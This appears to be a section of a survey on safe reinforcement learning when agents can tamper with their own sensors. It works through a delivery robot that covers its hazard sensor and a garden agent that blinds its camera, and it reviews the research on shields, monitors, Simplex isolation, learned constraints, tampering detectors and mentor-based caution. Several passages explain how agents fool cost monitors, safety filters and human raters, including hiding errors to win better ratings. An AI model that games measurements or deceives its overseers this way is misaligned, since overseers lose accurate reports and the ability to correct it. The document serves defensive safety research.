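| Fast route | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Careful route | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Fast route with the sensor covered | 9 | 0 | 3 |

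Here the reward is accurate and every parcel arrives, but the cost is false. This differs from the earlier example, in which the robot faked its position and received a false reward without delivering any parcels.

Without a budget, the robot has no reason to cover the sensor. With a budget of 2, its best policy is to take the fast route on every run, leaving the sensor uncovered on two thirds of runs and covering it on the rest. Its average return is ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × 9 ≈ 9.67. The multiplier settles at 1/3, where the fast route scores 9 after the penalty whether or not the sensor is covered, and the careful route scores 5.67. The measured cost is 2, exactly on budget, but the true cost is 3, the same as with no constraint. The mixture of routes without tampering had a return of 8 and a true cost of 2.

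Tightening the budget does not make anyone safer. When the budget drops from 1 to 0, the robot goes from covering the sensor on two thirds of runs to covering it on every run, and the true cost stays at 3.

The multiplier update also leads to this behaviour quickly. Suppose again that the multiplier starts at 0, the step size is 0.3, and the robot always finds the best option for the current multiplier. After two batches on the fast route, the multiplier is 0.6, so the fast route scores 8.2 and covering the sensor scores 9. The next batch has a measured cost of 0, which brings the multiplier back to 0, and the cycle repeats. In the version without tampering, the robot took seven batches to switch to the careful route.

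As with the false position, a budget of 2 makes tampering worthwhile whenever its return is above 4. The robot would stop covering the sensor only if doing so reduced its return by more than 6 units.

A robot is more likely to keep a safety sensor working if it also needs the sensor to steer. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that an agent has some reason to keep its observations informative if the reward function uses them too, but that this reason disappears if the reward function uses different observations. A robot therefore has especially little to lose by blinding a sensor that only measures cost.

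### What each safety method relies on

| Method | What it uses | Effect of a false reading |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier methods and CPO | Measured cost | A harmful policy appears to be within budget |
| Remaining-budget method | Measured cost so far in the run | The remaining budget looks too large |
| Shield | Current state and its labels | It permits an action that is unsafe in the true state |
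| Safety layer | Sensed value of each safety signal | The correction is too small, or there is none |
| Barrier or reachability filter | Estimated state | The margin of safety looks too large |
| Safety critic | Observations, and violation labels during training | The estimated risk is too low |

A false sensor reading can make the safety layer allow an unsafe action. In the earlier example, a data centre was at 24°C with a limit of 25°C, and the agent proposed an action that would raise the temperature by 3°C. Suppose the agent can blow cold air over the thermometer so that it reads 22°C. The layer predicts 22 + 3 = 25°C and passes the action unchanged, and the true temperature rises to 27°C. Dalal and colleagues trained the layer's model once, before the agent started learning, and found no benefit in updating it later. This keeps the agent's behaviour from distorting the model, but the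 layer still adds the predicted change to the current reading, which the agent may be able to alter.

Filters and shields can give the agent a reason to tamper even if they never penalise it. If a filter blocks the fast route whenever the hazard sensor is working, the robot can earn a reward of 6 by leaving the sensor alone or 9 by covering it. Methods that penalise interventions, such as SAILR, strengthen this incentive, because a falsely low risk estimate avoids the penalty just as well as safe behaviour does.

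A safety critic that keeps learning from the hazard sensor's labels will learn to treat fast trips with the sensor covered as harmless, and it would treat the bucket the same way. Freezing the critic after training it on a trustworthy log prevents this but also stops the critic from learning about new dangers.

### Attacks by outsiders

Much of the research on corrupted readings concerns an outside attacker. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) trained simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots with the PID multiplier method and then falsified their observations. The attacker could change each number in an observation by at most a small amount, ε, but could not change the true state or cost.

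Researchers have designed one attack to maximise cost and another to maximise reward. The second also causes safety violations if it pushes the reward above what the best policy within the cost budget earns, because any policy that earns more must exceed the budget. Someone watching the reward would not notice anything wrong. When the budget restricts the agent, the best policy uses all of it, so an attacker can easily push that policy over the limit.

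In one task, a car earned reward for driving fast but had to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. Without an attack, its average cost per episode was 0.16 and its reward was 561. Either attack raised the cost to about 184 and the reward to about 625. Training with random noise did not help, but training against the cost-maximising attacker kept the cost at 0.02 or less under both attacks. This lowered the car's normal reward by about 10%. In another task, which required driving in a circle, the same defence lowered the reward by 40% and did not remove all violations.

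Liu and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Falsifying a single observation raises the expected discounted cost by at most

2Lε (pC + γC / (1 − γ)),

where L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations, p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and C is the largest possible cost of a step. A policy that reacts smoothly to its observations is harder to attack.

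More recent work considers errors that build up over several steps. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, train a critic to estimate the worst total cost that such errors could cause:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ in Ω(s′) of Q(s′, a′) ].

Here Ω(s′) contains every action that a false observation within the permitted range could lead the policy to take in the next state. On a task with a rolling ball, the attack raised the cost of an undefended agent from about 5 to 242. Under the same attack, the cost was 29 for an agent trained against the older cost-maximising attack and 1.6 for one trained with the new method. Against the older attack, however, agents trained against that attack had a lower cost than those trained with the new method on all four tasks.

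The evidence on defences is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that adversarial training worked better than penalising the policy for reacting strongly to small changes in its observations. But in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that such a penalty reduced the harm from a newer attack, while the adversarial training they tested protected inconsistently.

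None of these defences addresses the covered hazard sensor. They train an agent whose observations are false, but they assume that the cost c(s, a) in the equation above is correct. The delivery robot's observations are accurate, but its cost comes from the covered sensor, so the same training only makes it better at keeping the measured cost low. The limit ε does not apply either, since an agent that covers a sensor can change its reading by any amount. Training also teaches the agent to resist an outsider who raises the measured cost, but it reinforces the agent's own tampering when that lowers the measured cost.

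### Allowing for wrong readings

Safety filters can also be vulnerable to outside attackers. *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (2026) notes that a sensor attack may deactivate a filter that relies on an estimated state, without setting off an anomaly detector.

One remedy is to allow only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the sensor readings. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) applies the barrier condition in this way. Take the robot that could approach a wall at up to half its distance per second. If its sensor reads 2 metres but could be wrong by half a metre, the robot has to assume 1.5 metres and slow down from 1 metre per second to 0.75. If the sensor could be wrong by 2 metres, the robot has to stop. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance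 under State Estimation Error* (2026) points out that filters with such strong guarantees can become impossible to find as the error grows.

*Secure Safety Filter* (2025) reconstructs the state from the attacked sensors, then applies a filter that allows for noise. Reconstruction needs enough correct readings. For example, if three distance sensors read 2, 2 and 5 metres and at most one reading is false, the distance is 2 metres, but if two can be false, it might be 5.

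Like the shields that allow for sensor errors, these methods assume a limit on the size of the errors or the number of corrupted sensors. An agent that can tamper with its own sensors may exceed that limit.

### Adding independent sensors

Identical sensors and programs tend to share design faults and fail together. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to combine different algorithms or kinds of sensor. If three sensors fail independently, each 1% of the time, all three fail together one time in a million.

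That calculation does not apply to an agent that gains by disabling all of them. Suppose the delivery robot has three hazard sensors, the cost counts if any of them detects it, and covering each sensor reduces the return by one. Covering all three leaves a return of 7, which is above the threshold of 4, so the robot still covers them on a third of its runs. It would take seven sensors to make tampering not worthwhile, and even seven would not be enough if the robot could cut the power to all of them at once.

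*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets for detecting such tampering. In one, short programs may remove a diamond from a vault, and three measurements check the hardness, shine and printed description of the contents. In one example, the diamond is gone, but the vault contains an equally hard rock and altered code returns the expected results for the other two checks. Of the 20,000 programs whose measurements the detector could not trust, 15% had measurements that disagreed, and in another 10% all three falsely indicated a diamond. Comparing the measurements with one another would miss that 10%. The researchers chose these proportions, which therefore do not show how often real agents would fake all three measurements. The detection methods they tried beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but fell short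 of the best achievable performance.

### Putting the check out of reach

Engineers often pair a learned controller with a simple backup controller and a monitor that switches between them, an arrangement called the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the architecture's purpose as letting the learned controller act only while the assumptions behind its safety hold. This works only if the learned controller cannot alter the monitor.

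Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, separated the neural network from the safety monitor on a small rover. A hypervisor, software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, gave each part its own processors, memory and devices. One virtual machine ran the neural network and had the camera and an internet connection. The other had no internet access. It read the LiDAR (a laser distance sensor), ran the safety monitor and controlled the motors. Data passed between them through two one-way buffers, so the neural network could propose a speed but could not overwrite the distances the monitor used.

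The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle and to 1 metre per second when closer, and stopped it when closer still. When the experimenters threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within 100 milliseconds. When a simulated attack doubled the network's speed commands, the monitor enforced its limits and the rover finished the course.

Isolation like this would stop an agent from rewriting its measured cost in memory, unless the agent could exploit a flaw in the hypervisor. Like a protected reward register, it doesn't protect against false inputs, such as a LiDAR reading that wrongly shows clear space. A fixed camera in the loading bay would be harder for the delivery robot to cover than a sensor on its own body, but the robot might still be able to block the camera's view or interfere with its connection.

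In the design by Bansal and colleagues, a safety layer checks each action the learned controller proposes. If the action is unsafe, the layer sends back the constraint and asks for another proposal. If that is also unsafe, the backup takes over. They prove that the final action is always safe if the check never approves an unsafe action, the system starts in a state where the backup can keep it safe, and both conditions continue to hold. They also let the safety layer use some output from the learned system, such as the position of lane markings, under conditions that limit how faults can spread. This part of their analysis treats information as flowing only from sensing to control. It leaves out the path from control back to sensing, through the physical world, that an agent creates when it covers its own sensor.

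### Calculating the cost from a model

A designer could calculate the cost from the robot's beliefs about its surroundings instead of the hazard sensor's reading. Everitt and colleagues discuss the same idea for rewards. The reward function uses the agent's belief state, which summarises its past actions and observations, instead of the latest image. A delivery robot that knows where the loading bay is would then incur a cost of 3 for the fast route whether or not the sensor works. Covering the sensor would lose one unit of return without lowering the cost, so the robot would go back to the honest mixture, with a return of 8 and a true cost of 2.

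This assumes that the belief state contains the facts that matter for safety and that the cost function evaluates them correctly. The agent must also have no reason to corrupt its own model. Everitt and colleagues show that it has none if it plans as though it will always use its current model, the reward function is fixed, and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions.

A model that only predicts the cost reading does not help, because after training on enough trips with the sensor covered, it will correctly predict a reading of 0. The designer has to calculate the cost from estimates of people and obstacles instead, which means defining harm in those terms.

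Training must also encourage the model to keep those estimates accurate. In a gridworld that Everitt and colleagues use, the agent sees only four nearby tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. Trying to add a fifth fake clears them all. Because the true view can return, a model trained to predict future observations predicts better if it tracks the real diamonds. If the delivery robot's hazard sensor stayed covered for good, and none of the robot's other observations depended on the people in the loading bay, training the model to predict observations would not encourage it to track those people.

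## Can constraints be learned from people or demonstrations?

A designer who cannot write down what counts as unsafe can try to learn it from people, who can block dangerous actions, demonstrate the task safely, or judge recordings of the agent. These methods work fairly well for harms that people can see. They can also produce a ban on tampering that nobody labelled as unsafe, but only under narrow conditions, and the evidence is mixed on whether learned bans extend to new forms of tampering.

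### A person who blocks actions

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, put a person between a learning agent and an Atari game. The game ran slowly while the person watched every frame. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead, and the agent received a penalty. After about 4.5 hours, a neural network called the Blocker took over for the rest of training. Because it had learned from the person's decisions, it did not need catastrophes to happen first, unlike a safety critic trained on logged violations.

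Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the experimenters chose some outcomes to forbid.

| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | Never happened |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | Never happened |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

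Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Agents that were penalized for forbidden actions but could still carry them out never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, they periodically forgot the penalty for entering the forbidden zone and entered it again. The Pong Blocker also worked on agents it had not encountered before, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone.

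The human labour time is the time per observation, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. A form of tampering that an agent rarely stumbles on would take just as long to label.

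*UniIntervene++* (2026) gives more of this work to a learned intervention agent, which decides when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control. A person can still take over if necessary.

### The Road Runner exploit

Agents trained on Road Runner often learn to die at the right moment on level 1, because this lets them repeat part of the level, where they earn more points than on level 2. The game counts the points correctly, so this is reward gaming, not tampering. Saunders and colleagues hoped that a Blocker which prevented every death on level 1 would prevent the exploit.

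An early version of the Blocker stopped the agent from deliberately getting killed in the usual way, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It moved along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote, the character that chases it, to kill it. The position looked unlike others in the game, which is presumably why the Blocker failed to stop the agent, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labeling mistakes in the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

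Here the overseer only had to recognise that the agent was about to die, not understand the exploit. Tampering often lacks such an obvious sign. In the tomato garden, a person watching from outside could stop the agent from stepping into the bucket, but only after working out what the bucket does.

### Inferring a constraint from what experts avoid

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses demonstrations by experts to infer the implicit constraints they obey (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). If an expert could have earned more reward by acting differently but didn't, a constraint may explain why.

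Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a calculation. They assume that experts usually choose behaviour with a high return but sometimes choose worse. In a world without chance, if constraint C permits a run ξ with return R(ξ), the expert chooses it with probability

P(ξ | C) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z(C).

Here β measures how closely the expert pursues reward, and Z(C) is the sum of e^(βR) over every run that C permits. Forbidding a run the expert never took reduces Z(C), which makes the demonstrations more likely. The best constraint therefore removes as much probability as possible without forbidding any demonstrated run.

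Suppose a human courier can take the delivery robot's fast route (return 10), its careful route (return 6), or a long detour (return 2). The courier takes the careful route five times, and β is 0.5.

| Constraint | Chance of one careful trip | Chance of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 0.002% |
| No fast route | 88.1% | 53% |
| No detour | 11.9% | 0.002% |
| Neither fast route nor detour | 100% | 100% |

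Banning the fast route explains the trips well and banning the detour explains almost nothing, but banning both gives the highest likelihood. Scobee and Sastry point out that an algorithm allowed to choose any constraint will always forbid everything the expert did not do. Their algorithm instead adds one simple ban at a time and stops when the next would improve the fit too little. In this example, it could ban the fast route and still allow the detour.

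Many constraints still fit the same data. The courier might be avoiding the loading bay, high speed or a particular door, any of which would rule out the fast route. Kim and colleagues note that if two constraints differ only in states the expert never visits, there is no clear way to choose between them. Their condition for identifying a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs. The tomato garden has 237,568 states with four actions each, so meeting the condition there would take 950,272 policies.

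### When abstaining from tampering is evidence

The false-position trick adds another option, with an observed return of 8. If the algorithm has already banned the fast route, the chance of five careful trips is only 0.12%, because the trick has a higher observed return than the careful route. Banning the trick as well raises the chance to 53%, about 450 times higher. If the trick had an observed return of only 2, banning it would less than double the chance, and the algorithm might not ban it. Scobee and Sastry saw the same effect in a gridworld where the goal lay to the right of the start. Their algorithm missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and left, because demonstrators would rarely have made that move anyway.

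This reasoning assumes that the courier could have faked the position and chose not to. A courier who had no access to the sensor, or never thought of the trick, provides no evidence about it. The algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a deliberate choice, so it bans the trick anyway, as long as its model includes the trick and the high reward that follows. The ban is correct here, but the same reasoning would also forbid using a sprinkler if the expert gardener did not have one.

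Kim and colleagues' method can find such tricks without a list of them. It repeats two steps:

1. Train an agent to maximise reward under the current constraint.
2. Choose a new constraint that penalises what agents have done so far as much as possible, compared with what the expert did.

They proved that if the true constraint is among the candidates, then after enough rounds, an agent trained under the learned constraint earns at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly more than the expert does. For example, if the true constraint is "never enter the bucket", an expert gardener never enters it, so the final agent would rarely enter it either, even though nobody labelled the bucket as forbidden.

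The constraint can change only after agents find and use the bucket during training, so the method needs a simulator that includes the bucket and its effect on the image. The candidate constraints must also include one that can exclude the bucket, which a constraint based on position could do but one based on collision force could not. To avoid needlessly broad bans, Kim and colleagues combine demonstrations of several tasks in the same environment. If some gardeners use a sprinkler, for example, the algorithm can learn that sprinklers are allowed.

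*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents an algorithm that learns constraints without unsafe trials. It learns a model of the environment from safe demonstrations, uses the model to generate similar behaviour with a higher reward, and treats that behaviour as evidence of what the constraint forbids. In simulated robot tasks, the method recovered constraints better than earlier methods that also used fixed data. But a model trained only on honest gardening has no data on what the bucket does to the image, so nothing in its training would lead it to predict a high reward there.

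### Learning a cost from judgements

People can also judge an agent's behaviour without demonstrating anything. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, learn a cost function from two kinds of answer: which of two runs is safer, and whether each run is safe. If Ĉ(τ) is the learned total cost of run τ, the usual model gives

P(a person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = σ(Ĉ(τ₂) − Ĉ(τ₁)),

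where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability.

Comparisons between runs show which is worse but not by how much, and checking a cost budget requires the amounts. Suppose the budget is an average of 20 per run, nine runs cost 10 each, and a tenth costs 150. The average is 24, which is over the budget. A learned cost function that assigns 30 to the tenth run still ranks every run correctly, but it lowers the average to 12, which is within the budget. Li and colleagues therefore push the learned costs of unsafe runs further above the limit.

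They tested the method on Safety Gymnasium. The comparison included an agent that received the true cost and a method from *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) that learns a yes-or-no cost. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Source of the cost | Goal: return | Goal: true cost (limit 20) | Button: return | Button: true cost (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 23.5 | 20.7 | 9.0 | 38.3 |
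| Li and colleagues' method | 23.4 | 18.5 | 8.7 | 37.5 |
| Yes-or-no cost | 5.8 | 8.2 | −2.0 | 4.3 |
| Usual comparison model | 24.3 | 27.0 | 9.0 | 50.8 |

The new method came close to the agent that knew the true cost, but it assumes that people never make mistakes or contradict themselves. *TraCeS* (2025) addresses the problem of identifying which steps caused a violation when people label only whole runs.

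*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that an agent learning both the reward and the constraints from one-bit human judgements can approach the best policy that satisfies the constraints. The main term in the number of judgements needed grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many judgements. The proof assumes that a better run is more likely to get a favourable judgement, and tampering can break this assumption by making a bad run look good.

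### What the labellers cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who judge an agent without seeing everything it does. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose a user values a failed installation at −5 and an untouched system at 0. If the user sees an error, they rate the run at −5. If they see no message, they might assume a 10% chance of a hidden failure and rate it at −0.5. Hiding the error therefore raises the rating by 4.5 points, although the installation still failed.

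Training on such ratings favours whatever looks best to the person. Lang and colleagues proved that, when each state always produces the same observation, a resulting policy that is not truly optimal makes its results look better than they are, gives up real value to make a good impression, or does both. They also found that an algorithm can sometimes recover the person's true preferences if it is given the beliefs the person forms from each observation. In other cases, even unlimited feedback leaves those preferences ambiguous.

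Safe-or-unsafe labels have the same weakness. Someone who sees only the agent's own image of the garden would label the runs in the bucket as safe, so the learned cost would be lowest there.

Even a labeller with a full record of actions can miss cheating. In *Terminal Wrench* (2026), a language model judging other models' work caught 82% of exploits when it could read their reasoning, but 44% when it saw only their actions and observations. Both figures are for a false-alarm rate of 5% on honest records.

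### From known tampering to new kinds

Most of the direct evidence on generalisation comes from classifiers that read text or code. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

A classifier trained only on examples of honest behaviour can mistake tampering for success. Roger and colleagues trained classifiers on cases with no tampering and then tested whether they could distinguish real successes from faked ones. On stories about an AI that had to meet a profit target, some scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate the fakes as more genuine. A method that learned from cases where the measurements disagreed did better on these stories. Such disagreement often means that an attempt to tamper partly failed, so these failures can help to reveal successful tampering.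 On a dataset of faulty programs, however, this method did worse than simpler ones.

Transfer also depends on how similar the reward hacks are. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, detectors trained on flattery and tested on padded answers, or the reverse, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.77. Detectors transferred to or from cheating on programming tasks had AUROCs of only 0.55 to 0.62.

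In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with six datasets of cheating and honest work. They trained a small language model on five datasets, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for each dataset. Training raised the score on five of the six. On one of these five, which contains reward tampering in which a model replaces the test that checks its answer, the score rose from 0.969 to 0.999. On the remaining dataset, training lowered the score from 0.869 to 0.729.

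The rise to 0.999 is encouraging, but the model could already recognise this trick before the extra training, so the trick was hardly new. Larger models with no special training classified 98% to 100% of the reward-tampering examples correctly, but those examples include only changes to reward code, not false sensor readings. The same models were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on long records of tool use than on the other datasets. Training can also teach a detector to recognise the format instead of the cheating. A detector trained on free-form answers scored 0.997 on new examples in that format but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions.

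Quan and colleagues used fixed records, whereas an agent in training keeps trying new behaviour and repeats whatever earns reward, as the Road Runner agent did after 16 million frames. If a detector misses even one trick that earns reward, the agent may come to use that trick most of the time, and the detector's high average score on old records would not show this.

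## Can caution about unfamiliar or irreversible actions stand in for labels?

An agent can sometimes avoid tampering that nobody has labelled by doing only what a trusted person or policy has done before. But this also rules out good actions that the person or policy never tried. Staying able to undo its actions and limiting its effect on the world are less effective against tampering, because an agent can often tamper without changing anything permanently.

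### Staying able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel's δ-safe policies keep the agent's chance of returning to its home state at or above δ. They need no list of forbidden states or handwritten cost function, because the algorithm computes that chance from the agent's beliefs about transitions. It first finds the safest way home from each state, then solves a constrained MDP in which the agent explores as much as it can while staying δ-safe.

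In one test, a simulated rover explored a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars for 15,000 steps. It could go down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so a crater could trap it. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.98 it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, measured by the fall in its uncertainty, and with δ = 0.7 it learned 11 times as much.

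This method would not keep an agent out of the bucket in the tomato garden. The agent can step out of the bucket on its next move and walk back to where it started, so a policy of staying in the bucket for the whole episode is δ-safe even with δ = 1. The delivery robot can likewise stop feeding its sensor a false position at any time.

Requiring reversibility can also forbid useful actions. If a house robot must always be able to return to a home state that includes the original eggs and flour, it may not bake a cake. If the home state includes only the robot's own position, it may bake, but it may also smash the crockery. The designer has to decide which facts the home state includes. Including "the camera works" would stop the robot from gluing the lens shut, but not from putting a removable cover over it.

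### Limiting impact

Impact penalties discourage an agent from changing what it could achieve later. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed a version called attainable utility preservation, which uses n auxiliary reward functions that need not have anything to do with the task. The agent's reward becomes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing, λ sets the size of the penalty, and Qᵢ is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after the action. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses.

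Corrupting a sensor therefore counts as impact only if it changes what the agent could achieve on the auxiliary rewards. A robot that permanently breaks the camera it steers by will do worse on almost any goal that involves moving around, so the penalty is large. But the penalty may be zero if the robot covers a hazard sensor that only measures cost, because it can still go anywhere and carry anything.

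This can fail badly with the bucket. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered, scored as in the garden's code, with little discounting. With seven tomatoes watered, an agent just below the bucket earns 0.56 by stepping in and 0.14 by waiting. Either way, it could spend the rest of the episode in the bucket, so the Q values of the two actions differ by only 0.42.

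An ordinary step through the garden has about the same penalty, because it moves the agent one step closer to the bucket or further from it. An agent that waters the tomatoes has to keep walking and is penalised repeatedly, while an agent in the bucket incurs no further penalty because it is already doing nothing. A larger λ therefore makes the bucket more attractive relative to watering. Other auxiliary rewards would give different results, but to choose ones that reliably penalise tampering, the designer has to know which sensors matter.

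### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, start from the problem that nobody can define every bad outcome in a complex environment. Their agent has a mentor, which can be a person or a policy known to be safe. It also has a set of possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it learns. At each step, the agent does the following:

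1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst-case return across these models.
3. It samples one world model and one model of the mentor, and calculates what the mentor would earn in that world. If this beats the worst-case return by more than a random margin, or if the worst-case return is zero, the mentor chooses the action. Otherwise the agent follows its own policy.

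The main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w),

where w is the initial probability of the true world model. The proof imagines a second model that matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the ratio of this model's initial probability to w. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the set that the agent considers. Any policy that causes E then has a worst-case return of zero, so the agent either does something else or defers to the mentor.

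This caution covers tampering that nobody has identified. If the mentor is a gardener who never steps into the bucket, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either. The gardener doesn't need to realise that using the bucket is cheating, whereas a person who trains a blocker by stopping dangerous actions would.

Cohen and Hutter also discuss wireheading informally. Suppose an agent cannot tell whether its reward is the number typed on a keyboard or the satisfaction of the person typing. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect little reward from seizing it, because it assumes the worst case, in which the reward depends on the person's satisfaction. Cohen and Hutter do not regard this argument as settled.

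The theorem requires a great deal of pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. If the mentor chose every action for a while first, the true model would start with a higher probability and a lower β would suffice. The exact calculation is also intractable except for very simple sets of models, yet the set must contain the true world model and be rich enough to include the imagined second model for each event the designer cares about.

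The agent can't distinguish bad novelty from good novelty. If the gardener has never turned on the sprinkler, the theorem protects against the sprinkler just as it protects against the bucket. The protection also depends on what the mentor has done before. If the mentor covers the camera even once, to clean it, the event "the camera is covered" has a precedent and the theorem no longer protects against it.

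A pessimistic agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent's expected return eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance of asking the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent learns to pick heads more than half the time, so it does better than the mentor using only actions the mentor already takes.

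### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

An untried action might lead to high reward forever or to low reward forever, and an agent working alone cannot find out which without trying it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied how often an agent needs a mentor's help. At each step, the agent sees an input and either acts or asks the mentor to show it what to do. Each step's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe on that step, so the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's.

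To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent has to apply them to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that if it copies what the mentor would do for another input x′, the payoff changes by at most

L‖x − x′‖,

where L is a constant and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs. This assumption is not enough by itself. They proved that if the agent asks on a shrinking share of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small regions, where the right action in one region gives no information about the right action in another. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most of them.

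They therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Their algorithm mostly follows policies that fit the mentor's past answers, but occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks when the current input is too far from every input where the mentor demonstrated the proposed action. If n numbers describe each input, regret shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows roughly as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)).

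These rates are slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent whose inputs each contain two numbers would have a regret of about 0.06 after a million steps and would ask a question on 25% of them. With ten numbers per input, the regret would be about 0.5 and the agent would ask on 72% of steps.

The approach has an unusual advantage against tampering because the agent never sees the payoffs. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so a false reward cannot attract it. The guarantee holds for every payoff function that fits the similarity assumption, so a designer could count tampering as a catastrophe in the analysis without describing it to the agent.

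However, tampering may not fit the similarity assumption well. In the garden, moving up is harmless from every floor cell except the one below the bucket, and that cell is only one step from its neighbours, so the constant L has to be large. A large L weakens the guarantee. The agent also judges familiarity from its inputs, so it may not ask for help if a corrupted image resembles an ordinary scene.

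In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. They proved that in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states, the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and its rate of asking for help can both approach zero. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will outperform its mentor. They describe an earlier result by Kosoy (2019) in which the agent does approach the best possible return, but that result requires a mentor who takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one, and it covers only finitely many states and hypotheses.

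### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, let the agent learn from the observed reward but penalise it for spending its time differently from a trusted policy. The occupancy measure μ_π(s, a) is the share of time, discounted, that policy π spends in state s taking action a. If π₀ is the trusted policy, the agent maximises

J_R(π) − λ √χ², with χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a)² / μ_π₀(s, a) − 1.

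Here J_R is the discounted average of the observed reward per step, and χ² is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The weight λ is σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the observed reward under the trusted policy and r is the correlation between the observed and intended rewards under that policy. The penalty is therefore heavier when the correlation is weaker. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) later built on the same framework.

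Laidlaw and colleagues proved that a policy earns more intended reward than the trusted policy if its observed reward is higher by more than the penalty. Suppose the trusted policy spends 1% of its time standing in the bucket and another policy spends all its time there. Then χ² is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, and with r = 0.9 the penalty is about 4.3σ. If the trusted policy never enters the bucket, the penalty is infinite.

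The designer must estimate r, which requires some knowledge of the intended reward, but only for the trusted policy's ordinary behaviour. People could score a sample of honest gardening without ever having seen the bucket.

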